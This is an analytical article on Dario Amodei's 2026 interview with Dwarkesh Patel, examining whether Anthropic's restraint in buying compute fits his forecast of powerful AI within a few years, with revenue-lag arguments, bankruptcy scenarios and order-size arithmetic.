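# Dario Amodei on why Anthropic does not buy computing power as if AGI were certain

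## Amodei's forecasts and the question about Anthropic's spending

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He expects AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners within a few years, but he has also said that Anthropic must not buy computing power as though that were certain. Dwarkesh Patel asked him how the two positions fit together in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview for Patel's podcast on 13 February 2026. Amodei had just guessed that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. Patel said that someone who believes this should want the biggest data center he can get, because the market for a machine that does everything a Nobel laureate does runs to trillions of dollars. Yet Amodei had been presenting Anthropic as more careful about such purchases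 than its competitors, and that caution seemed rational to Patel only for someone who expected slower progress.

Amodei answered that the two views are consistent. Whether they are depends a good deal on what he has forecast and how sure he is, and his wording has varied more than the usual summaries suggest.

### What the money buys

Compute is the industry's word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, get it from data centers full of specialized chips. The usual measures are dollars a year and the gigawatts of electrical power that a data center can draw. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs very roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, and that the whole industry was probably building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so a company that orders early in 2026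 is deciding how much compute it will have in 2027 or 2028.

These contracts, called compute commitments, bind the buyer to pay for computing power in future years, and the buyer owes much of the money whether or not it uses the power. Even with the restraint at issue in this dispute, Anthropic's commitments are very large. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that they came to $895.4 billion, based on the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

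The company uses compute for training and inference, and the same hardware can do either. Training builds a model by adjusting numbers that start out random, first using huge quantities of text and then using tasks that come with a score. Inference is running the finished model for users, which is what customers pay for. In Amodei's account, the company only partly controls the split. It fixes its total compute a year or more ahead and aims for some division, perhaps half and half, but demand then determines how much inference it has to run, and training gets the rest.

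In 2017 Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that progress in AI depends mostly on a few basic ingredients and little on clever techniques. He recalled seven of these ingredients for Patel. The first was raw compute, and the others included the amount and quality of data and the length of training. He still holds the hypothesis, so he expects more compute to produce better models as well as serve more customers. That makes it harder to see why he would want less compute than he could get.

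### What he means by powerful AI

The common name for what Amodei forecasts is AGI, artificial general intelligence: AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He dislikes the term and writes "powerful AI" instead. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI might do, defined it by six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write very good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
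- It can use everything that a person working remotely uses, from text and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials or direct experiments, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can take a job that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, with questions where something is unclear, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
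- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may slow it down.
- The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together on one, as people do.

Amodei summarizes this list as a "country of geniuses", which is a demanding standard. When Patel brought up people who say that AGI is basically here and only its adoption is slow, Amodei disagreed. He said that if such a country existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it.

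The forecast matters for spending because the number of geniuses depends on how many copies of the model the hardware can run. A company that buys twice the compute gets roughly twice as many geniuses.

### The forecasts, from 2023 to 2026

Patel first asked Amodei for a three-year forecast in August 2023. Amodei expected systems that would be hard to tell from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In 2026, Patel said this had turned out right but that he was dissatisfied, because he had assumed such systems would automate large parts of white-collar work and they had not.

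Amodei first gave a date for powerful AI in his October 2024 essay, where he wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but that there were "also ways it could take much longer". He gave no latest date. He then set the question of timing aside and assumed, for the sake of the essay, that it would come reasonably soon. In February 2026 he remembered the forecast as firmer. He told Patel he had said "2026, maybe 2027", and called this his hunch, one that might be off by a year or two. He was now treating the earliest plausible date as a best guess, with a much smaller margin of error. Although this is not what he published, a critic can fairly hold him to the later version because he adopted it himself.

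Amodei was vaguer in January 2025, when he spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Windows Central, he said he did not know whether AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2027. He said it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". The Express Tribune then used 2027 in its headline, *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025), where only the word "may" expressed his doubt.

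Anthropic's forecast gave a window of a few months, whereas Amodei had named only a starting point. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog an answer that Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, had given to *Politico*. Clark expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners "in late 2026, or early 2027". When Patel cited the same dates to Amodei in 2026 as Anthropic's prediction, Amodei did not dispute them and said that the description of the systems came from his own essay.

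In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei wrote that such AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out. He gave "a decent chance" to its arriving within one to two years and "a very strong chance" to its arriving in the next few. He based this on the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks, and on a feedback loop in which AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code and so sped up work on the next models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the essay as a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, although Amodei had used "very strong" for the longer period.

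In this series, Amodei gave percentages only in the interview with Patel a few weeks later. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%; in 2019, when he first noticed the effects of scale, he would have given his idea a chance of about 50%. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to disasters from outside the technology, such as turmoil inside several companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He attributed the other half to work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He had almost no doubt about coding, because programs can be tested, and expected AI to do the whole job within one or two years. He was nearly sure about the hard-to-check work too, because models that train on checkable tasks already get better at others.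 Later in the conversation he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%".

Amodei gave the shorter forecast in reply to a question about video editing. Patel employs video editors, who learn his taste and his audience's over about six months, and he asked when an AI would be as good as an editor with that experience. Amodei replied that the country of geniuses could do it, and guessed one to two years, maybe one to three. He called this "more like a 50/50 thing". He said that models still had to become reliable at operating a computer, but that their scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from perhaps 15% to between 65% and 70% in about fifteen months. He also estimated that AI coding tools were now speeding up work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

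These claims differ greatly in strength. Amodei is close to certain about ten years, but his figure for three years, taken literally, means even odds. He professed "very high conviction" about "a few years" and gave no figure. Minutes after the 50/50 remark, when the talk turned to compute, he said there was only a little uncertainty on the technical side and that the date would not be off by much. That is hard to reconcile with an even chance of missing a three-year window. It is also an odd way to defend Anthropic's spending, since the 50/50 figure is by itself a decent reason not to order data centers as if powerful AI were sure to be running in them by 2028. Amodei hardly used that figure and based his defense on revenue.

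In his later statements, Amodei still expected powerful AI soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei (2026) wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". In September he shifted his emphasis to slowing down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The same month, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as saying that a slowdown might give safety research "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He did not name a year, and "critical levels" may not mean quite the same as powerful AI, but the remark suggests he expected models to reach those levels soon enough for an extra year or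 two to matter.

A skeptic will notice that the technology Amodei forecasts seems hardly any closer. In January 2026, restating his 2024 essay, he put it one to two years away, and in June he again said a year or two. The earliest date in his forecast has moved from 2026 to 2027. That is a small slip for a prediction about a technology without precedent, and well within the error he allows himself, but Anthropic must order its compute one to two years in advance, so the slip is as long as its shortest wait for delivery.

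### The charge as an argument

Patel did not set out his objection in steps, but it has a clear structure:

1. Amodei believes that powerful AI is one to three years away.
2. Powerful AI would be worth trillions of dollars as soon as it exists.
3. Whoever believes both of these things buys all the compute obtainable.
4. Anthropic does not buy all the compute obtainable.

Therefore Amodei does not fully believe his own forecast.

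Patel said that Anthropic's caution made a lot of sense to him, because he thinks a country of geniuses is hard to build and a long way off. But he doubted Amodei's forecast. He told Amodei that Anthropic's purchases looked like those of a company whose chief executive expects AI to generate trillions of dollars of value in about ten years. Amodei said that this was not his view.

The first premise is a little stronger than what Amodei said, since he gave even odds. He did not contest the fourth. He granted that Anthropic spends somewhat less than some of its rivals but insisted that it was "buying a hell of a lot". The argument also has a gap, because its conclusion follows only if Amodei himself accepts that powerful AI would immediately be worth trillions. If he does not, Anthropic's orders are not evidence of whether he believes his forecast dates.

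His reply goes through that gap. He disputes premise 2, because he thinks the revenue may trail the technology by an unknown number of years. He disputes premise 3 as well: a company has to order compute before it knows when the money will come, so even a firm believer in the technology has reason to order less than everything. (By September he had another possible ground for restraint, the wish to see capabilities advance more slowly, but in February he argued from the company's finances.)

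Amodei had raised the objection to premise 2 before Patel questioned him. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that even a country of geniuses would run into physical and practical limits. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he used the same delay to reconcile two of his predictions, that AI might be more capable than everyone in one to two years and that it would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years.

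## Why revenue may arrive years after the technology

Amodei begins his answer to premise 2, the claim that powerful AI would be worth trillions as soon as it exists, by describing two exponentials. The first is the growth in the models' capability. The second, which follows from the first, is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and the economy. He told Patel that both are fast. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast", a phrase he repeated several times.

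Amodei said he was unsure how long revenue would lag behind the technology. Once the "country of geniuses" exists, the trillions in revenue might take one or two years to arrive. He could imagine it taking five years, but was skeptical that it would.

Amodei's position falls between two views that he admitted to caricaturing. In one, AI takes forever to spread. In the other, self-improving models surround the sun with energy collectors almost at once. His evidence for this middle position was Anthropic's revenue, which by his account reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. That growth shows fast adoption, but it is weaker evidence of a lag, because the models were improving over the same years. Revenue alone does not show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from customers catching up with models they already had.

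### Procurement and vaccines

Amodei illustrated the delay inside firms with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI. It is very easy for a programmer to set up, and he saw no technical reason why one at a big company should start later than one at a startup. Yet individual enthusiasts and young startups adopt it many months before a large company that sells food. At the large company, lawyers and the security and compliance staff have to approve the tool, and someone has to set up accounts for everyone. Executives who do not follow AI closely have to understand why they should spend, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Some customers shorten their usual procurement process because they find the tool so productive, but adoption still takes time. Amodei thinks even a country of geniuses would face some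 of this delay, though it might be compelling enough to multiply revenue by three to five, or even ten, in a year when revenue is already in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

His other example was curing disease. Someone has to discover the drug, manufacture it, get it approved and deliver it to patients. The COVID vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone, he said, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote parts of Africa, decades after the first vaccine. He called polio the most difficult case and did not expect most of the economy to be like it.

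The cures are a less useful example than the software for a question about Anthropic's revenue. A drug company would pay for AI while it was looking for a drug, just as it pays its chemists now, years before any patient bought the drug. A regulatory delay would hold up the drug company's income, but it would hold up the AI company's income only if the AI company had agreed to wait for a share. Amodei raised the question of how the two would divide the money but did not answer it.

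Both examples apply an idea from *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it, Amodei borrowed from economics the idea that adding more of one input helps little when another is missing. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposed asking how much greater intelligence helps with a task when other things are in short supply, and he named five limits. The outside world has its own speed, so cells in a dish don't grow faster because the biologist is smarter. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Human laws and habits restrict what people can do, as do the laws of physics. He thought that greater intelligence would make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing experiments that no longer need live animals.

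Amodei worked out the case of biology most fully. He guessed that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. That would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He was even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. Many experiments can run at the same time, but some must wait for the results of others, and each takes a certain time. So the delay he had in mind is mostly a fixed wait, after which a great deal of progress may come at once. This is difficult for a company with data centers, because it has to pay for them during the wait.

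The essay and the reply to Patel are consistent about the mechanism. Their timescales look different, with 5 to 10 years for biology in the essay and one or two for the trillions in revenue in the interview, but revenue can arrive before every disease is cured. If the money comes as soon as Amodei expects, cures cannot be its main source. Most of it would have to come from work that needs no clinical trial, such as programming and office work, where the obstacles are lawyers and security reviews. The disease example therefore supports a longer lag than he expects. Amodei was also more hopeful in the essay than the polio comparison suggests, guessing that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

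### "Diffusion is cope"

Patel thinks diffusion is a weak explanation and calls it "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He had made the same charge ten weeks before the interview in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which argued that people blame slow adoption to avoid admitting that the models lack the abilities most jobs need (Patel, 2025). He wrote that a real AGI would be much easier to take on than a person because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers cannot easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but with AI they could start another copy of a model they had already vetted. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, and in the interview Patel put the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion a year.

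He also quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. Byrnes wrote that AGI will be able to join the same way.

Amodei replied that diffusion is real and does not come only from the limits of the models, and he gave the Claude Code example. Patel then granted that there would be a slight slowdown, and explained that he was really disputing the claim that AGI is basically here already. Amodei rejects that claim too, so the two hardly disagree about the present.

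Byrnes's comparison is the best criticism of Amodei's argument about the future. Amodei described Claude Code as a product that a company buys, but he defines powerful AI as able to do whatever a remote employee does. Nearly all the tasks on his list, from rewriting an old program to explaining the new system to managers, are intellectual work that powerful AI would do better than the staff. Amodei partly anticipated this objection when he said that the model can rewrite the old software but someone still has to tell it to.

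That answer is better than it sounds, because an AI genius cannot give itself access to a firm's payroll system, and the people who can will want to know who is responsible if something goes wrong. An immigrant engineer fills an existing job, with a manager, a contract and a body of employment law, but no such job exists for an AI worker. Hiring one engineer also changes a firm very little, whereas trillions in revenue would require firms to take on enough AI labor to change how they run. These obstacles make a lag of a year or two believable. A five-year lag is much harder to defend, because by then a firm that had adopted AI could take a good deal of business from one that had not.

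Evidence from 2026 does not settle the matter. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, a data scientist at Anthropic, saw no sign yet of the job disruption his chief executive had been forecasting. Slow diffusion would explain that, but so would Patel's view that the models are not good enough. As long as AI falls short of Amodei's definition, either explanation would lead us to expect much the same disappointing figures.

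### Other work for the geniuses

Patel said that if customers such as the bank JPMorgan or the drugmaker Moderna did not want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies. Amodei never answered this directly. When Patel turned to clinical trials, Amodei broke in to agree that they would go much faster. In his essay, he blamed much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, which need huge studies to show any effect. He thought trials of a drug that works well could take about a year from start to finish. Patel was willing to assume a year too, so even on his terms, the lag in medicine would only shrink to about a year.

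An AI-run software company selling to the food company would face the same legal department, but one that traded in financial markets would not need approval from any customer's procurement office. Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a later interview on the same podcast, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to the host, said that the trading firm Jane Street earns far more from the AI it buys than Anthropic profits from selling it. Jane Street sponsors the podcast and Patel gave no figures, so this is at most a hint. But it suggests that an AI company need not wait for the slowest customers, a possibility Amodei did not address in his February reply.

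Dwarkesh Patel next suggested that Anthropic put the geniuses to work on AI itself, since Amodei believes that smart people working on AI produce self-reinforcing gains. Amodei asked whether there was much more to gain from $1 trillion a year of compute than from $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel said. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but returned to the danger of going bankrupt first.

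He gave a fuller reason later, when Patel asked why a company should not put more than half its compute into research. Amodei said the returns are logarithmic, so a model's performance rises by the same amount each time its developer multiplies the compute by the same factor. In his made-up example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and spends half of it on training. Raising that share to 70% adds $20 billion to training and multiplies the training compute by 1.4. The gain is about 15% of what a tenfold increase would bring, since log₁₀ 1.4 ≈ 0.15. A company spending $1 billion on training could get the same gain for another $400 million. Amodei thought the $20 billion might do more good serving customers or hiring better engineers.

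The arithmetic is right, but it supports Amodei's case less well when the sums are larger. He told Patel that the industry's compute roughly triples every year. At that pace, a factor of 1.4 equals less than four months of growth, which a company might well forgo. Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of 3.3, or about thirteen months of growth. If the leading companies change places every few months, as Patel said, a rival thirteen months ahead in compute would have a serious advantage. Patel also pointed out that the diminishing return on a genius could still be very high. The logarithm describes only the test score, and a small gain in the score may be worth a great deal of money.

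Another problem is that the logarithm describes training with more compute but the same methods, and research changes the methods. If AI does the research, each improvement also produces better researchers. Economists have tried to work out when this feedback would cause runaway progress, which they call an intelligence explosion. The answer depends largely on *r*, roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress can speed up if *r* is above 1, but it fades if *r* is below 1, even when research is fully automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though its data are limited and its models simplified.

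The same paper is less conclusive about compute, which researchers need to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, the available data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. The argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depends on a related condition, that extra thinking can readily substitute for scarce compute in AI research. If it cannot, something like Amodei's diminishing returns still applies, but if it can, the geniuses speed up the work that makes the next geniuses, and the logarithm cannot be used to estimate what the extra $20 billion would buy.

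In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that he expected powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because things other than intelligence would come to limit it. He also argued in the interview that a company that spent all its compute on training would have no revenue, could not raise money and so could not buy the next year's compute. That holds even if an intelligence explosion is coming, unless it comes before the company runs out of money.

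Anthropic's use of compute fits Patel's side of this exchange better. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Research therefore took 60% of the total, more than the 50% in Amodei's example. Dylan Patel gave the same 60% for a typical leading lab in 2026 and expected it to rise. He said the share had been rising for about three months because Anthropic was adding more compute each month while its monthly revenue gains had leveled off. But weak demand would produce the same pattern, since research gets whatever compute customers don't use.

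Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is harder to explain away. In his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve itself. By his summary, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A company can believe that and still decline to buy a trillion dollars of compute, but it can hardly also believe that extra research compute is worth little.

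### Trillions before 2030

Even if revenue can trail the technology by years and research cannot fill the gap, Amodei's position differs from the ten-year view that Patel suspected him of holding. Amodei found it hard to see how there would not be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

He also described the slowest scenario he found plausible. In this scenario, the real country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue, apparently for the whole industry, has reached the low hundreds of billions. The geniuses then push it into the trillions by 2030, taking two years because diffusion is at the slow end of his range. He suspected it would happen sooner.

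Going from $200 billion to $2 trillion in two years means multiplying revenue by about 3.2 each year, which is near the bottom of the range Amodei gave earlier, "3-5x, or 10x". If the same rise took five years, revenue would grow by less than 60% a year, far below anything he expects from such a product.

The five-year lag is not part of Amodei's forecast. If the geniuses came in 2028 and the trillions five years later, the date would be 2033, well past the latest date he called plausible and close to the ten-year view he rejected. He mentioned a five-year lag when defending Anthropic's caution, but his optimistic forecast allows only two years. He should be held to the two-year lag, which makes the case for caution depend on how much a delay of only a year or two could damage a company that had already ordered its compute.

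## How buying too much compute could bankrupt the company

A delay of a year or two is dangerous for Anthropic because it commits to paying for compute a year or two before the data center is ready and it finds out how much its customers want to use. Amodei bases his reply to premise 3, the claim that anyone who believes his forecast would buy all the compute they could get, on this risk. Someone who believes the forecast but guesses wrong about revenue may go bankrupt before the technology becomes profitable.

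His estimate of the wait is, if anything, short for a new site. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI tracked 13 large American data centers through satellite images and permits, and estimated that they take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), a March episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Dylan Patel said that OpenAI had signed the vast majority of its compute on five-year deals. If a five-year deal starts when the site is ready, a company that orders early in 2026 could still be paying in 2032.

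Amodei estimates future demand mainly from past revenue, which he said had reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. He seems to mean annualized revenue, which scales up a recent month to a full year and so exceeds what a growing company actually earned that year. He describes three straight years of tenfold growth, but revenue started from zero in 2023, so only the two later increases can be expressed as multiples. In a July 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said two more such years would take revenue well into the hundreds of billions. He was not predicting that, and said he always assumes growth will slow.

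### The cone of uncertainty

Patel's question about Anthropic's caution referred to an interview Amodei had given ten weeks earlier, on 3 December 2025, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. There Amodei described a "cone of uncertainty", the widening range of revenues Anthropic might have by the time its compute arrives. Perez (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors* that Amodei said he would be "really dumb" to assume that tenfold growth would continue. He did not know whether revenue a year later would be $20 billion or $50 billion, and he planned for the lower end.

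Those two figures are about two and five times Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025. If 2027 were equally uncertain, revenue at the end of that year could be anywhere from $40 billion to $250 billion. A company ordering compute two years ahead has to choose one amount for that whole range.

Amodei's answer is to buy an amount of compute that Anthropic could pay for even if things went badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* quoted him as wanting to be confident "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, meaning one where revenue is so low that it has only a one in ten chance of being lower. In July he had put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at perhaps 20% or 25%. If he still held a similar view in December, the bad case he was planning for was probably one in which AI had stopped improving. Doubt about the technology, which he played down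 to Patel, may therefore have influenced Anthropic's compute orders.

A company can follow this rule more easily if it has a high gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Amodei said margins determine how much buffer the cone has, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025), a newsletter report from the conference. He considered Anthropic safer than companies that sell mainly to consumers, because its business customers bring higher margins and steadier revenue. He also made conservative assumptions about chips, which lose value when faster and cheaper ones come out.

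Amodei said some competitors were "YOLOing", slang for betting everything because you only live once. He would not name them, though reporters took him to mean OpenAI. He warned that a company could overextend itself if its deals required it to make $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. In the slowest scenario he later gave Patel, the whole industry's revenue reaches only the low hundreds of billions by 2028.

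In February he told Patel that "responsible" had referred less to the absolute amount than to whether a company had thought it through. He had the impression that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet". A company can do the sums carefully and still place a very large order, so the contrast Patel started from was partly about how companies decide what to buy.

### A trillion-dollar order

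Amodei gave an extreme example in which Anthropic's revenue keeps growing tenfold a year. The company began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue, so two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then, for a total of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue were even $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year, or if the growth came a year late.

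The table compares that bill, and the $300 billion a year Amodei mentioned as an alternative, with annualized revenue at the end of 2027.

| Revenue from the start of 2026 | Revenue, end of 2027 | After a $1 trillion bill | After a $300 billion bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grows 10x a year | $1 trillion | $0 | +$700 billion |
| Falls a fifth short of that | $800 billion | −$200 billion | +$500 billion |
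| Grows 5x a year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$50 billion |
| Grows 10x, but a year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$200 billion |

A trillion-dollar order for computing power is a much worse bet than Amodei made it sound. Even fivefold growth would bankrupt the buyer, and fivefold was the top of the range he gave in December.

In his $800 billion case, by contrast, the company would go bankrupt only if growth also stopped. If revenue kept growing at nearly the same pace, it would pass $1 trillion in about five weeks, and the company would need to borrow only about $11 billion before then. If revenue stayed at $800 billion, the company would lose $200 billion a year for five years.

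The two slower cases are ruinous even if growth continues at the same pace. Before revenue caught up, the trillion-dollar buyer would lose about $400 billion in the fivefold case and about $600 billion in the year-late case. For comparison, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned capital spending of at most $520 billion for 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026).

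With a bill of $300 billion a year, the same two gaps shrink to about $3 billion and $56 billion. A company might be able to borrow enough to cover them. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for a building plan that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders would be harder to persuade after disappointing growth, but a company with a $300 billion bill might survive a one-year error that would certainly bankrupt a company with a $1 trillion bill.

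These simplified sums include no cost except compute and no source of money except revenue, although investors had put $30 billion into Anthropic early in 2026. They also have the whole order arrive on one day, and they leave out any income from renting unwanted compute to someone else. Renting it out would help least when the company most needed the money, since it would probably have too much compute when AI was selling badly everywhere. Amodei's example also has the company spend all its expected revenue on compute, which is more than his own account of the business requires.

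### Why profit can mean a shortage

Patel asked why Anthropic planned to become profitable in 2028, when it might want to put every dollar into more geniuses. Amodei answered with a toy model that used invented round numbers. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training and half for inference. The $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of revenue, so the gross margin is two-thirds. After paying for all its compute, the company makes a profit of $50 billion.

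The actual split depends on demand. Suppose customers want $70 billion of inference instead of $50 billion. Revenue rises to $210 billion and profit to $110 billion, but only $30 billion of compute is left for training. If customers want just $30 billion, revenue is $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, while its researchers have more compute than they planned for. Hence Amodei's remark that profit happens when a company has underestimated demand, and loss when it has overestimated it. (He said the company would stop being profitable once inference fell below half the compute, but on his numbers it makes money until inference falls below a third.)

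Patel concluded that Anthropic was forecasting a profit because it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei denied this. He said that 2028 was a best guess for investors and that the company could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. His denial fits his model, in which a company that predicts demand exactly still makes $50 billion and only a higher profit indicates a shortage.

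Profit indicates little about a company while training costs are rising fast. In another of Amodei's invented examples, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so the model makes a $2 billion profit overall. But that same year the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses money however well it predicted demand.

The toy model also weakens the trillion-dollar example. If $100 billion of compute goes with $150 billion of revenue, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue needs only about $667 billion of compute. If it bought that much, revenue of $800 billion would cover the compute and leave about $133 billion. The two slower cases would still be disastrous.

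The same ratio explains Amodei's point about margins as a buffer. Suppose Anthropic buys $20 billion of compute, the most it could pay for if revenue were only the low figure he gave in December. If half of that compute goes to inference and the gross margin is two-thirds, it can support $30 billion of revenue, so demand can exceed the low figure by half before the company has to turn customers away or take compute from training. With a gross margin of 50%, the same compute could support only $20 billion of revenue, leaving no room for extra demand.

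### How large an order makes sense

Amodei gave no formula for the size of an order. Retailers have a standard one for goods that spoil, such as newspapers, and applying it to his toy model gives an illustration of the trade-off, though he did not use it himself. Consider one more dollar of inference compute. If customers want it, it brings in $3, so not having it costs the company $2 of profit. If they do not want it, the company has wasted $1. It should keep adding to the order until the expected losses on the two sides are equal. Where *F* is the probability that demand turns out no higher than the order:

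2 × (1 − *F*) = 1 × *F*, so *F* = 2/3

With margins this good, the company should therefore buy more compute than it will probably need. It should order for about the 67th percentile of demand, an amount with a two-in-three chance of being enough.

The formula maximizes average profit, but it doesn't account for the chance that one bad year could bankrupt the company. A shortage loses Anthropic some sales, but it can order more next time, whereas a large enough surplus would bankrupt it and lose all its future profits as well. If that risk makes each surplus dollar as bad as losing $4, the best order falls to the 33rd percentile, because 2 ÷ (2 + 4) = 1/3. At $18, it falls to the 10th. Amodei buys enough to serve more demand than that, but he wants to be able to pay the bill even in the 10th-percentile case.

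Anthropic also has reasons to order more compute. Customers who cannot get enough of Claude may go to a competitor and stay there, and researchers can use any inference compute that customers leave idle. If that research is worth half of what the compute cost, each dollar spent on surplus compute loses only 50 cents, and the best order rises to the 80th percentile. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years ought to value the research highly, even with the logarithmic returns Amodei described. But research seldom brings in cash soon enough to pay this year's bill, so it does little to reduce the danger of bankruptcy.

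### If a rival buys the trillion

A company that orders less compute because it fears bankruptcy may lose to a competitor that orders more. When Patel raised the possibility that a competitor would buy the trillion dollars of compute, Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. That is a fair answer about OpenAI, which depends on AI revenue and outside investors much as Anthropic does, but a poor one about Alphabet. Alphabet planned to spend up to $185 billion in 2026, by Ma's account, and could cover a bad year from its advertising business. The data centers would also survive a bankruptcy, because creditors would sell or rent them to someone else, perhaps cheaply.

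Suppliers also limit how much compute a company can buy, even if it is willing to risk everything. Dylan Patel said that suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because it did not have the money, then agreed once it had raised more. He still thought OpenAI had done better than Anthropic, whose caution had left it short of compute in 2026.

Dwarkesh Patel also objected that if powerful AI is at most three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. Amodei had just explained that he would not sign for that much starting in mid-2027 because nobody could produce it, and because the buyer would go bankrupt if powerful AI arrived in mid-2028 instead. Producing that much may also be impossible by 2029. An order for 2029 mostly avoids the second problem because it already allows for the technical delay, but revenue could still lag behind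 the technology.

Patel meant only that Amodei's statements were inconsistent, not that Amodei should buy more compute. In the March episode, he complained that people had mocked him as if he had urged the head of a huge company to gamble.

### What the industry is building

In his last answer, Amodei said the world is already building what his forecast requires. He expected the computing power the industry adds each year to roughly triple annually from its 2026 level. Dylan Patel gave a later forecast in August. The costs in the table are Amodei's projection multiplied by his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year.

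| Year | Added capacity, Amodei | Yearly cost | Added capacity, Dylan Patel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $100–225 billion | 30 GW |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $300–600 billion | 50 GW |
| 2028 | 100 GW | $1–1.5 trillion | about 70 GW |
| 2029 | 300 GW | $3–4.5 trillion | no figure |

Amodei said this came to multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, exactly what Patel would expect from someone with his views, though on Amodei's numbers new capacity reaches that level only in 2029. Dylan Patel expected a faster start and slower growth, but both forecasts add up to about 150 gigawatts over the three years to 2028. He also expected each new generation of chips to do several times as much work per watt as the previous one.

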